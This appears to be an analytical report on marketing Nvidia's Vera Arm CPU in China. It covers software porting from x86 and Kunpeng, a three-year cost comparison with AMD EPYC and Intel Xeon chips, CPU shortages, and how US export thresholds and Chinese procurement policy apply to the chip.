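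Meta will run servers with only Grace chips, Vera's predecessor, in its production data centers and is already testing Vera, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Meta will deploy standalone Nvidia Grace CPUs in production*. Software that works on Grace should also work on Vera. Nvidia says Meta gets up to twice the performance per watt on some of its work, but a company like Meta has the resources to tune its programs for one chip.

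### Keeping two kinds of server

Few buyers would replace all their x86 servers at once, so most would have to build and test each program for both x86 and Arm, store both versions and make sure each server receives the right one.

*Taming the Variants* (Henderson, Azad and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of testing software on both x86 and Arm servers across 44,243 projects at Google. Google runs each test on at least one of the two during the day and completes the missing tests before a release. This costs about 25% less than running every test on both each time. If testing on both costs twice as much as testing on x86 alone, Google still pays about one and a half times as much as it would for x86 alone. With this approach, about four more errors a day take over 12 hours to find.

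A buyer can limit these costs by moving only a few programs. Google's fifty largest users take up about 60% of its computing, and the company found it could use its Arm servers well without moving everything. A Chinese company with 300 Vera servers could fill them with one or two large services and leave its other software on x86.

### The Arm software base in China

China has a large stock of Arm software because of Huawei's Kunpeng chips. The number of Kunpeng cores in Huawei's cloud rose from 9 million to 15 million in a year, according to Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* (September 2025). That would be about 234,000 chips if each had 64 cores. Huawei also says more than 25,000 applications have Kunpeng versions. A year later it claimed over 4.16 million Kunpeng developers and 7,200 partner companies, according to 凤凰网's *华为发布业界首个NPO技术超节点，openEuler成为中国服务器操作系统份额第一*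 (2026). The developer count probably includes many people who registered once and did little, so the core count is a better sign of real use.

Most of these servers need a version of Linux that supports Arm. The main Chinese one is openEuler, which Huawei started and a foundation now oversees. It runs on Arm, x86 and RISC-V chips, according to openEuler's *Key Feature*. 李 (2026) reported in November, in *openEuler发布面向Agentic Infra的操作系统*, that the foundation expected installations of openEuler and related systems to pass 22 million. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan forecast that these systems would take 61% of China's market for new server operating systems in 2026.

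Those figures overstate the Arm base, because they include x86 servers. AMD has adapted all its server processors to openEuler, according to openEuler's *Empowering AI Acceleration*, and both AMD and Intel are members of the project. In its June bulletin, openEuler (2026) listed 1,425 ready-made container images and 2,729 products that had passed its compatibility checks, without separating Arm from x86. Still, a company that uses openEuler on Xeon servers can keep the same commands, package names and update system if it moves to Arm, so the move disrupts its staff less.

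Alibaba rents out Yitian servers, so it must already have an operating system, virtual machine software and monitoring tools for Arm. The rental service alone doesn't show how many of the programs behind Alibaba's shopping sites have Arm versions.

### From Kunpeng or Yitian to Vera

Google's experience suggests that most programs that run on Kunpeng and Yitian will also run on Vera. Google uses automatic health checks when it first moves a program to Arm. Christopher and colleagues consider these checks unnecessary when Google introduces a new chip with an instruction set it already uses, because the differences between the chips are too small.

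The programs may not run at their best, though. Huawei's *What Is the Kunpeng Computing Industry?* describes two toolkits, DevKit and BoostKit, that help programmers build and speed up software for Kunpeng. A database tuned this way may divide its work to suit Kunpeng's caches and groups of cores, or use encryption hardware built into the chip. On Vera it would need different settings and perhaps a different encryption library. Yitian is probably closer to Vera in this respect, because its cores come from Arm's standard range and, like Vera's, have 128-bit vector units.

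Poor tuning might not matter much at first, except that the buyer would get less speed than it paid for. A Vera core is probably about twice as fast as Huawei's newer core, so a program moved from Huawei's core to Vera could lose a third of its speed to bad settings and still run about 1.3 times as fast as before.

Memory-ordering errors are a smaller risk here, but they remain possible. Arm's rules allow chips to reorder memory operations, and chips differ in how often they do so. A faulty program could therefore run correctly for years on Kunpeng and then fail on Vera.

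### Systems built around Chinese AI chips

One of the people who spoke to Reuters in June said that, besides compatibility, another obstacle was the difficulty of moving work that companies had built around domestic AI chips. The source was anonymous, and the published account included no examples. But the concern is plausible, and openEuler's recent work shows what the difficulty might involve.

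At a developer conference in May, openEuler (2026) presented software that runs sandboxes for AI agents. It starts many sandboxes quickly by sharing saved copies of them through Huawei's Kunpeng SuperPoD, a group of tightly linked servers. A company could install openEuler on a Vera server, but it would lose that feature or have to rebuild it another way. A speaker at the same event described a system from China Telecom's cloud business that uses Kunpeng, Ascend and openEuler together to load very large AI models faster. Replacing Kunpeng with Vera would mean modifying and retesting a system that already works.

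Running existing software is harder when Vera is the host CPU for Chinese accelerators. An AI program on Huawei's Ascend accelerator, for example, calls PyTorch, the most common toolkit for AI models. PyTorch then calls Huawei's CANN software, which controls the accelerator through a driver. All of this software has to work on the host CPU.

The upper layers of Ascend's software have become easier to get. Programmers can now install Ascend support directly from PyTorch's website, as 凤凰网 reported in September. Huawei has also made CANN open source, according to GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026), and connected it to other common tools such as vLLM, which serves models to users. But none of this shows that Ascend's driver and circuit boards work in a Vera server, and someone would have to retest the combination after each update. Buyers of accelerators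 from Hygon, Cambricon and others would have to ask each maker whether its driver and boards work in a Vera server.

If Vera only runs sandboxes, it doesn't need these drivers. The source's concern is serious for companies that want to replace their host CPUs, but fairly minor for those that want to add sandboxes.

### How easily agents' tools move

Nvidia's best answer to compatibility concerns is that AI agents mostly use Python, Linux commands and containers, all of which are available for Arm. This is largely right. Pultz, who wrote in 2026 about moving to Amazon's Arm servers, found that interpreted code moved without any work, but compiled extensions needed Arm versions.

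Containers built for x86 also can't run directly on Vera, because they hold compiled programs. Many publishers offer x86 and Arm versions under the same name, and the server downloads the right one. Older and private containers often come in only one version, as Uber found.

How much software compatibility matters depends on the service. A company launching a new agent can choose sandbox tools that support Arm. But if it wants to train a model on thousands of existing coding tasks, each with its own container, it may have to rebuild many of those containers. Some old projects will fail because they depend on a library version that predates Arm support. The company could drop those tasks or keep a few x86 servers for them.

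A coding agent also has to test software for the machine that will run it. If the agent fixes a program on Vera that a customer then runs on a Xeon, the tests could pass on Vera but miss an error that appears only on x86. Google's experience suggests that such errors are rare. Henderson and colleagues found that the tests Google postponed until just before a release failed less than 0.1% of the time, but this figure covers only programs that already worked on both kinds of chip. Testing on Vera would be of little use for code with hand-written x86 routines.

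### Programs that remain tied to x86

A company can't recompile a program for Arm if it bought the program without the source code. The supplier may not offer an Arm version either, or may no longer exist, as can happen with an old accounting system. The company can then use translation software or keep the program on an x86 chip, such as one of Hygon's.

Switching to Arm is harder for cloud companies because much of the software on their servers belongs to customers. Alibaba can recompile its own programs, but not those of customers who rent virtual machines. It also can't move a running x86 virtual machine to a Vera server during maintenance, as it can between two similar Xeon servers. Vera therefore suits a cloud company's own services, or a separate product that customers choose knowing it uses Arm.

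Pultz warns that small supporting programs that collect logs or watch for intruders also need Arm versions. The best-known ones have them, but a company that must use a particular security program may have to delay its move until the maker releases an Arm version.

Habit is another obstacle. In December 2026 Nvidia announced servers that combine Vera with GPUs for ordinary companies. In *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (Martin, 2026), C.R. Howdyshell, who heads an American company that installs Nvidia systems, expected slow adoption because many customers are new to Arm and keep to technical standards they know. This is probably less of a problem in China, where many state-owned companies and telecom operators have used Kunpeng for years. But those customers are also the most likely to stay with Kunpeng.

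### Porting with AI tools

AI has made porting software to Arm cheaper for companies that have the source code. Google built an agent that tries to compile a program for Arm, reads the error messages, edits the code and tries again. To test it, Google's engineers undid 245 of their earlier fixes and asked the agent to redo them. It succeeded in 30% of cases in 2025. With newer models, it now succeeds in 73.5%, according to Ranganathan and Dobson.

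Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on open-source software. They took 163 packages that compiled on x86 but not on Arm, and OpenAI's GPT-5 repaired 103 of them, in an average of 31 minutes each. The next best model they tried repaired 47. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. Many of the failures had ordinary causes, such as a missing header file or an outdated compiler setting, which may be why GPT-5 could fix so many.

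It is harder to judge how well AI can port hand-written vector code. In *VecIntrinBench* (2025), AI models correctly converted between 36% and 88% of the test routines, but from Arm to RISC-V rather than from x86 to Arm. A correctly converted routine may also run slowly. Christopher and colleagues expected complex vector code to remain difficult for AI. Their agent also did poorly on memory-ordering errors, though they tested it on only a handful.

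An agent's repair is also only as reliable as the tests that check it. If the shop's tests never run the code on two cores at once, the agent will report success and leave in place the bug that allows free purchases. Companies can hand most of the work to an agent, but those without thorough tests have to write them first.

Cheaper porting makes it easier to leave Intel and AMD, but it doesn't favor Vera over Huawei's Kunpeng, which also uses Arm. A Chinese company that ports its software to try Vera will find it easier to buy from Huawei later.

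## Price, running cost and delivery times

Vera appears to cost considerably more per chip than the Intel and AMD chips with known prices. It also does more work than many of them, so its total cost is close to that of AMD's fast 64-core chip. Which of the two is cheaper depends on the negotiated price and the kind of program. Faster delivery could win Nvidia some customers who face long waits for Intel chips, but Vera seems to have little or no delivery advantage over AMD.

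### What Vera costs

Nvidia gave no price when it announced Vera (Digital Applied, 2026). The best available figures are estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Reuters published in June 2026. SemiAnalysis expected a single Vera to cost "well north" of $20,000 before bulk discounts, and a full rack of 256 to cost around $10 million, depending on the memory.

The rack price works out at about $39,000 per chip, but it covers much more than the chips. In *Nvidia* (2026), Patel, Xie and Nishball of SemiAnalysis describe a rack with 32 trays of eight Veras each, four trays of network switches, copper cables and liquid cooling. Packing the chips so tightly lets Nvidia use copper cables instead of optical links, and they say the savings exceed the cost of the extra cooling.

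Memory is probably the largest item after the chips. A 32-gigabyte server module cost $239 in November 2025, according to Techdator (2025), or about $7.50 per gigabyte. Techstrong.it reported that server memory prices then doubled in the first quarter of 2026, which suggests about $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the 1.5 terabytes that a Vera can hold would cost about $23,000, more than the low estimate for the chip. A rack with full memory and chips at $20,000 each would cost $11 million before networking and cooling. The $10 million estimate therefore seems to be based on less memory, cheaper memory or discounted chips.

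It is also unclear whether the $20,000 for a single Vera includes any memory. This matters a great deal in the cost comparison below.

### Intel and AMD prices

Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P launched in 2024 at a list price of $17,800. Intel cut this to $12,460 in 2025 and raised it to $13,955 in July 2026, according to *Intel confirms price hikes on select consumer and server CPUs* (Shilov, 2026). TechSpot later reported that Intel planned to raise CPU prices by another 10% on October 5. If that applied to the 6980P, its list price would now be about $15,350.

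AMD's 64-core EPYC 9575F sold for about $7,600 in February 2025, and the 96-core EPYC 9655 for less than $8,000, according to channel9.pages.dev's *Intel Announces Xeon 6500P + Xeon 6700P Processors*. Both prices predate the 2026 increases. Intel lists the Xeon 6980E+, which has many small cores, at $9,850.

| Chip | Cores | Price | Kind of price | Per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 88 | over $20,000 | Estimate, June 2026 | over $227 |
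| Xeon 6980P | 128 | $13,955 | List, July 2026 | $109 |
| Xeon 6980E+ | 264 | $9,850 | List | $37 |
| EPYC 9575F | 64 | about $7,600 | Market, February 2025 | $119 |
| EPYC 9655 | 96 | under $8,000 | Market, February 2025 | under $83 |

Chinese buyers have seen larger price increases than those in Intel's list prices. A source told Reuters in July that prices of some server CPUs in China had risen more than 40% since January, and that some were still rising by over 10% a month, according to AsiaOne's *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (2026).

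Intel attributed its July increases to supply costs and strong demand. *Intel Hikes CPU Prices, Adding to PC Industry’s Cost Pressures* (Li and Liu, 2026) cites analysts who also point to rising costs. But according to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Raises CPU Prices; Flagship Xeon Up US$1,495* (2026), Intel raised the prices of only some desktop chips, which suggests that demand mattered more. If so, Intel's prices may fall when the shortage eases, which would make Vera look more expensive.

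### A cost comparison for one job

Suppose a company needs servers that compile code and run tests around the clock for three years. It is choosing between Vera and the EPYC 9575F, the AMD chip from 2024 whose cores come closest to Vera's in speed. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- Vera costs $20,000 without memory, the lowest price that fits SemiAnalysis's estimate.
- The EPYC costs $10,640, which is its 2025 price plus 40%.
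- Each core gets 8 gigabytes of memory, at $15 per gigabyte for both chips, although they use different types.
- Vera draws 421 watts and the EPYC roughly 430, as in the Phoronix test of October. Cooling and other losses add 30%.
- Electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.
- The SPEC CPU 2026 integer scores measure the work done: 462.5 points per Vera and about 313.6 per EPYC.

For Vera, three years are 26,280 hours, so the electricity costs 0.421 × 26,280 × 1.3 × $0.10, or about $1,440. The full calculation is as follows:

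| | Vera | EPYC 9575F |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $20,000 | $10,640 |
| Memory | $10,560 | $7,680 |
| Electricity | $1,440 | $1,470 |
| Total per chip | $32,000 | $19,790 |
| Chips needed for the work of one Vera | 1 | 1.475 |
| Cost of that work | $32,000 | $29,200 |

The EPYC is about 9% cheaper for the same work. Vera would have to cost about $17,200 to match it. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

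| Change | Vera | EPYCs doing the same work |
|---|---|---|
| None | $32,000 | $29,200 |
| Vera costs $25,000 | $37,000 | $29,200 |
| Vera's $20,000 includes its memory | $21,400 | $29,200 |
| The EPYC still costs $7,600 | $32,000 | $24,700 |
| Memory costs $30 per gigabyte | $42,600 | $40,500 |
| Electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour | $33,400 | $31,400 |
| The same compiler (GCC) for both | $32,000 | $32,500 |
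| Phoronix's average from May | $32,000 | $21,800 |
| Nvidia's selected coding tests | $32,000 | $36,800 |

The price of electricity hardly matters, since it would have to reach almost 50 cents before Vera became cheaper. The price of memory also makes little difference as long as it is the same for both chips, because they need about the same amount for the same work.

The choice of benchmark changes the ranking. The EPYC's official score benefits from AMD's own compiler, which raises the score of a similar AMD chip by at least 11%. Without that advantage, the two chips cost almost the same. Phoronix's average favors the EPYC much more, but some of those tests probably left cores idle. The last row uses a comparison that xpu.pub (2026) reports but calls cherry-picked, in which Vera had a 1.7-fold lead over a high-density EPYC on coding-related parts of the SPEC suite. The row assumes that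 this lead is per core, like Vera's 1.5-fold lead across the whole suite, and that Vera would have the same lead over the EPYC 9575F.

The result depends just as much on Vera's price. If Vera costs $25,000, which is one reading of SemiAnalysis's "well north", the EPYC wins even with the same compiler, except in Nvidia's selected tests, where the two are roughly level. If $20,000 covers both the chip and its memory, Vera wins in every row except Phoronix's average, where the two are about level.

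The comparison leaves out the rest of the server, such as the board, disks and power supplies. A company needs about 47% more EPYCs than Veras, and therefore more boards and cases. If these parts cost more than about $5,900 per chip, Vera becomes cheaper in the basic case. The comparison also leaves out the cost of moving software to Arm.

### Larger x86 chips

The Xeon 6980P costs about $31,000 per chip at its July list price, on the same assumptions. By Phoronix's average, a company needs 1.55 of them to do the work of one Vera, at a cost of $48,100. In AMD's model, the Xeon does 1.7 times as much work as Vera, so the same work would cost $18,200. The $48,100 figure is more relevant to programs that can't use every core, and the $18,200 figure to busy web servers and databases.

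The 128-core EPYC 9755 does 97% as much work as Vera in Nvidia's own SPEC test. It would be the cheaper choice at less than about $14,300. If AMD's scores are right, its newer 96-core Venice chip could cost up to about $28,000 and still be better value than a $20,000 Vera. Vera's price is therefore easiest to justify while Venice is hard to get.

### The price a domestic chip would have to beat

Huawei and Hygon supply many of their CPUs inside complete systems, so a price for the chip alone is less useful to their customers. But the same method gives a rough upper limit on what a Kunpeng could cost and still compete with Vera.

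A Vera core is probably about twice as fast as Huawei's newer Kunpeng core, so one Vera matches about 176 Kunpeng cores. A test that takes twice as long also occupies its memory for twice as long, so at 8 gigabytes per core, the Kunpeng servers need $21,120 worth of memory, twice as much as Vera. To offset the extra memory cost, the 176 cores would have to cost no more than about $9,400 in total, before counting any difference in electricity. That works out to about $54 per core, or $3,400 for a 64-core chip.

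Expensive memory therefore favors fast cores. The limit is less strict for a website or database that needs the same amount of memory however fast its cores are. Even this rough calculation is difficult for Hygon's chips because the speed of the current cores is uncertain. Hygon's customers also avoid the cost of moving to Arm, which could outweigh a difference in hardware prices.

### The CPU shortage

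Intel told Chinese customers in early 2026 to expect waits of up to six months for some server CPUs. It was rationing its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, according to Reuters' *Intel, AMD Notify China Customers of Long Delays for CPUs* (2026). AMD's waits were shorter, at eight to ten weeks for some products, according to Evertiq's *Chinese customers face long waits for US-made server CPUs* (2026). Nikkei reported in March that the average wait for a CPU had grown to as long as eight to 12 weeks, from one or two weeks before the shortage, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Opens Vera CPU Sales to China as Early as August* (2026).

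AMD called the global market "tight" in May and expected supply to remain limited. In July, the server maker Inventec warned that shortages of CPUs and memory would keep growing from the third quarter. *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) also quotes a source who said some companies avoided talking about shortages because they feared suppliers would send their parts elsewhere. Public reports may therefore understate the problem.

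The shortage had not ended by late October, when Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had been unable to meet demand in the third quarter. Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, reports three causes:

- Intel's newer manufacturing process was yielding too few working chips and taking too long.
- The whole industry was short of the advanced organic substrates on which Intel mounts its latest Xeons.
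- An explosion that month at an Intel factory in Israel killed two workers and shut the plant, which would reduce fourth-quarter shipments of 10-nanometer server CPUs.

Intel makes its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons with a refined version of that 10-nanometer process, so the accident may lengthen the wait for these chips, which Intel was already rationing in China.

AMD has shipped far more. Its server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled in the third quarter (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Supply was still a central topic on its November earnings call, as Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reports, and AMD said its server CPU revenue could double in 2027.

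The shortage doesn't affect everyone equally. An executive at an American company that installs Intel systems told Martin he had seen no shortage, probably because server makers such as Dell had reserved enough chips for ordinary businesses. The large cloud companies want far more chips and are the most likely to run short. They are also the customers Nvidia wants for Vera in China.

### Whether earlier delivery can win orders

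In June, Nvidia gave Chinese customers a delivery date in August, a wait of about two months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia preps to sell its Vera CPUs into China* took this as a sign that these customers were near the front of the queue. The wait is four months shorter than Intel's longest, but about the same as those AMD quoted in February.

It can be worth paying more for a server that arrives four months sooner. If a company plans to replace its servers in three years, one that arrives four months late works for 32 months instead of 36. The company could pay 12.5% more for the earlier server at the same cost per month of use. It could justify paying even more if the missing CPUs kept expensive AI chips idle or forced it to turn away customers.

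Chinese buyers' contracts with Intel and AMD suggest that these buyers worry more about going without chips than about overpaying. Under the agreements that Reuters described in July, customers typically commit to a quantity for about a year without a fixed price. These agreements also make it harder for Nvidia to win the same customers, who have already committed part of their budgets.

Rising EPYC prices could help Vera too. In the comparison above, the EPYC loses its advantage once it costs more than about $12,500. If its price kept rising by 5% a month, roughly the pace implied by a 40% increase between January and July, it would reach that level in a little over three months. Nvidia could also raise Vera's price in the meantime.

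The time advantage is smaller for companies that have to move their software to Arm. If porting and testing take four months, these companies save no time compared with waiting for a Xeon. A company that already has Arm servers, such as Kunpeng or Yitian machines, could start sooner and might prefer Vera even at a somewhat higher price.

Vera's supply is also limited. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometer process, and Patel and colleagues say a shortage of capacity on that process is holding back production of AI accelerators. Nvidia has to divide its share of that capacity between Vera and its newest GPUs. It named no Chinese company among the first to receive Vera in August, so the promise of early delivery is weak evidence of how long a Chinese customer would wait now.

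Vera buyers also face the memory shortage. Fortune (2026) reported in August that many servers with Nvidia's AI chips would become over 15% more expensive from early 2027 because of memory. Vera servers need a lot of memory too, and they can't ship without it, even if CPUs are available.

### Negotiated prices in China

Large buyers rarely pay list price, and retail prices can also differ widely from it. In 2025 a major retailer sold the Xeon 6980P for $6,190, about half of Intel's list price at the time, according to Khan in *Intel Xeon 6 6980P Hits A Record Low Price Of $6,190*. By mid-2026, some Xeon 6 chips cost about twice their mid-2025 retail price. List prices had moved much less, so they are a poor guide to what a Chinese cloud company paid in either year. Discounts depend on order size and the supplier's relationship with the customer, and US list prices exclude Chinese taxes and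 distributors' margins.

SemiAnalysis's estimate for Vera has a similar limitation because it excludes bulk discounts. Nvidia could afford to offer them, as Fortune puts Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, at 75%. If Vera earned the same margin, a $20,000 chip would cost about $5,000 to make, and Nvidia could sell it for $15,000 and still keep two thirds of the price. Vera would then be cheaper than the EPYC in the basic comparison. Nvidia has little reason to give such a discount while supply is short, except perhaps to keep a large Chinese customer.

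Server makers have raised prices by up to 45% months after customers signed contracts, and the cost of CPU servers with a lot of memory has tripled, according to *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026). A Chinese buyer comparing Vera with an EPYC therefore needs quotes that cover complete servers with the same amount of memory, give a delivery date and limit later price increases.

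## US export rules and Chinese rules on foreign chips

Vera falls well below the level at which US rules restrict AI chips, so Nvidia can probably sell it to most Chinese companies without a license. Chinese government offices have to choose CPUs that pass a security assessment, and the first list of approved processors contained only Chinese designs. Officials have also reportedly told telecom operators to replace foreign CPUs. Private cloud companies seem free to buy Vera, as they are to buy Intel's and AMD's chips. But the Chinese government held up Nvidia's H200 for months after the US government had approved it, and it could do the same to Vera.

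### The US measure for AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It scores AI chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers

TPP is based on multiply-adds, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Each multiply-add counts as two operations. Nvidia rates the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Many chips run half as many operations per second when the numbers are twice as long, so multiplying by the bit length gives similar scores at different lengths. The seller has to use the highest score.

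The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets the thresholds. A data center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a license for China. Between 1,600 and 4,800, the outcome also depends on TPP per square millimeter of silicon, which stops sellers from avoiding the rule by offering many small, dense chips. The AI chip rule doesn't apply below 1,600.

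### Vera's score

Vera's score can be estimated from its vector units:

1. A 128-bit unit holds sixteen 8-bit numbers, so it performs 16 multiply-adds, or 32 operations, per cycle.
2. Six units on each of 88 cores perform 16,896 operations per cycle.
3. At an assumed 4 GHz, that is 67.6 trillion operations per second.
4. Multiplied by 8 bits, the score is 541.

The clock rate is too high, since Vera typically peaked at 3.2 to 3.3 GHz in Phoronix's October test. At 3.3 GHz, the score is 446. But the number of operations may be too low. Glenn K. Lockwood lists Vera's instruction set as Armv9.2, which includes instructions that multiply small matrices of 8-bit numbers. Each of these instructions performs 32 multiply-adds instead of 16, so the score doubles if all six units can run one every cycle.

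| Chip or limit | TPP |
|---|---|
| Vera at 3.3 GHz | 446 |
| Vera at 4 GHz | 541 |
| Vera at 4 GHz, with table instructions | 1,081 |
| Lowest score at which the AI chip rule can apply | 1,600 |
| Score at which it applies whatever the density | 4,800 |
| H200 | 15,832 |

Even the highest estimate for Vera is a third below the lowest threshold, so Vera probably belongs in a less restricted category. This may be the category for other chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second, which is listed in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Chips in that category normally need no license for China unless the buyer or the use is restricted. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Vera CPU is its side door back into China* said in June that it was unclear whether Nvidia would need a license. The calculation makes a license requirement unlikely, although only an official classification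 would settle the question.

AMD's 128-core EPYC 9755 would score about 1,075 at its top clock rate, also below the threshold. Intel's recent Xeons score higher because each core has a special unit for AI calculations. A 64-core fifth-generation Xeon would score about 2,000 at its base clock of 1.9 GHz, so the density test would matter, but its large silicon area keeps its density low. Intel was still selling this generation in China in early 2026, and rationing it among customers there, even though it scores well above Vera.

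### The limit on whole computers

A separate rule covers complete computers, whatever chips they contain. It uses adjusted peak performance, a measure based on operations on 64-bit numbers. For ordinary processors, the formula multiplies trillions of these operations per second by 0.3 to give a result in weighted teraflops. AMD (2026) lists 2.673 for the EPYC 9575F and 5.391 for the 192-core EPYC 9965. Intel also publishes this measure for its processors.

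Vera peaks at about 7 trillion 64-bit floating-point operations per second, which counts as 2.1 weighted teraflops under US export rules. The limit has been 70 weighted teraflops since the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) raised it.

| System | Weighted teraflops |
|---|---|
| Server with two Veras | 4.2 |
| Server with two EPYC 9965s | 10.8 |
| Limit | 70 |
| 256 Veras, counted as one computer | 535 |

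A server is far below the limit, but 34 Veras would exceed it if they counted as a single computer. A full rack, counted the same way, would be more than seven times the limit.

The rack probably doesn't count as one computer. The rule counts processors together when they share memory directly through hardware, or when specially designed hardware makes them work as a unit. The two Veras in a server share memory, so they count together. Different servers in the rack exchange data through network switches and software, as servers in any data center do. The answer would be less clear if Nvidia sold the rack with a special interconnect that joined the memory of dozens of chips. A Chinese customer could avoid the question by buying two-socket servers instead.

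This limit gives Vera no disadvantage against x86. It would take only 13 of AMD's 192-core chips to reach it.

### Restricted buyers and uses

The United States keeps an Entity List of organizations that need a license to receive almost any American technology, even chips that most Chinese companies can buy without one. The list includes Huawei, Hygon, Phytium, Loongson and the server makers Sugon and Inspur. Nvidia would need a license to ship Vera to Inspur, even if Inspur were building servers for a cloud company that is free to buy the chip. Without a license, another manufacturer would have to build the servers. Intel and AMD face the same restrictions.

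The US Entity List has stopped CPU sales to China before. In 2015 the US government refused Intel a license to supply Xeon chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and put four Chinese supercomputing centers on the list. China completed the upgrade with its own accelerator.

Export restrictions can also depend on who owns the buyer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025) describes a September 2025 rule that extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by restricted companies. The government suspended the rule that November, until November 9, 2026. Large Chinese groups have hundreds of subsidiaries that the rule could cover, so sellers now have to check whether the suspension is still in force.

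Many ordinary chips and computers also need a license if they are for military buyers, military uses or supercomputers in China. KPMG (2022) gives the rule's definition of a supercomputer as 100 petaflops of 64-bit calculations (100,000 trillion operations per second) within 41,600 cubic feet. Reaching that would take about 14,300 Veras at 7 trillion operations per second each, or 56 full racks. The trial order of more than 300 servers that Reuters described would come to about 4% of the limit. A cloud company that later filled a large hall with Vera racks could reach the limit, even though each chip and server was exempt.

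### Washington's approval and Beijing's delay

The H200's history is a better guide to what Beijing might do about Vera than to how Washington would treat it, because the H200 needs a US export license.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse applications for such chips. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Vera's performance is low enough that it doesn't need this review.

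The conditions require the exporter to show that the sale won't make American customers wait longer. Shipments to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. The buyer has to screen its customers to keep out unauthorized remote users. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

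The US licensed about ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had received any by June. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had withheld approval to support domestic suppliers. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

Beijing loosened its block in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). Beijing was deciding on imports case by case. The American licenses were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *First Nvidia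 H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) reported that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which didn't have enough electricity to run them.

Sales then grew quickly and stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, Hopper, to China in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On November 17, Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, said it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that she didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. It is unclear which government, if either, caused the halt. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that it raised doubts about the future of the whole licensing arrangement.

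The US approved far more chips for China than were delivered. The bureau approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by a House committee and reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". At an assumed $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

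Beijing has less reason to block Vera than the H200 if its aim is to create demand for domestic AI chips. Vera doesn't compete with those chips, and a CPU shortage would slow the data centers that use them. But China also wants to build up its CPU makers, and Kunpeng and Hygon chips can already do much of the work Vera would do. The case for protecting domestic CPUs may become stronger as their supply improves.

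### Data centers outside China

Chinese customers planned to install Vera in their overseas data centers first. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that advanced AI chips need a US license when the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, even if the chips go to another country. This requirement doesn't cover Vera either, because its score is too low, so a Chinese company should be able to install it in Singapore on the same terms as in Shanghai.

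US export rules used to let a Chinese company rent Nvidia GPUs in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that remote access to a computer was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closed much of this gap. It requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach it. The threshold also applies to the combined computing of several data centers that share their work as a single system.

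Data centers that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers there. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to align the rules on remote access with those on shipping chips.

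The rule covers AI chips above the existing thresholds and the computers that contain them, so it doesn't cover a server with only Vera chips. Even if regulators added CPUs to the total, 600 Veras would contribute about 324,000 points, less than 3% of the limit. A server that combines Vera with Nvidia's newest GPUs is covered because of the GPUs.

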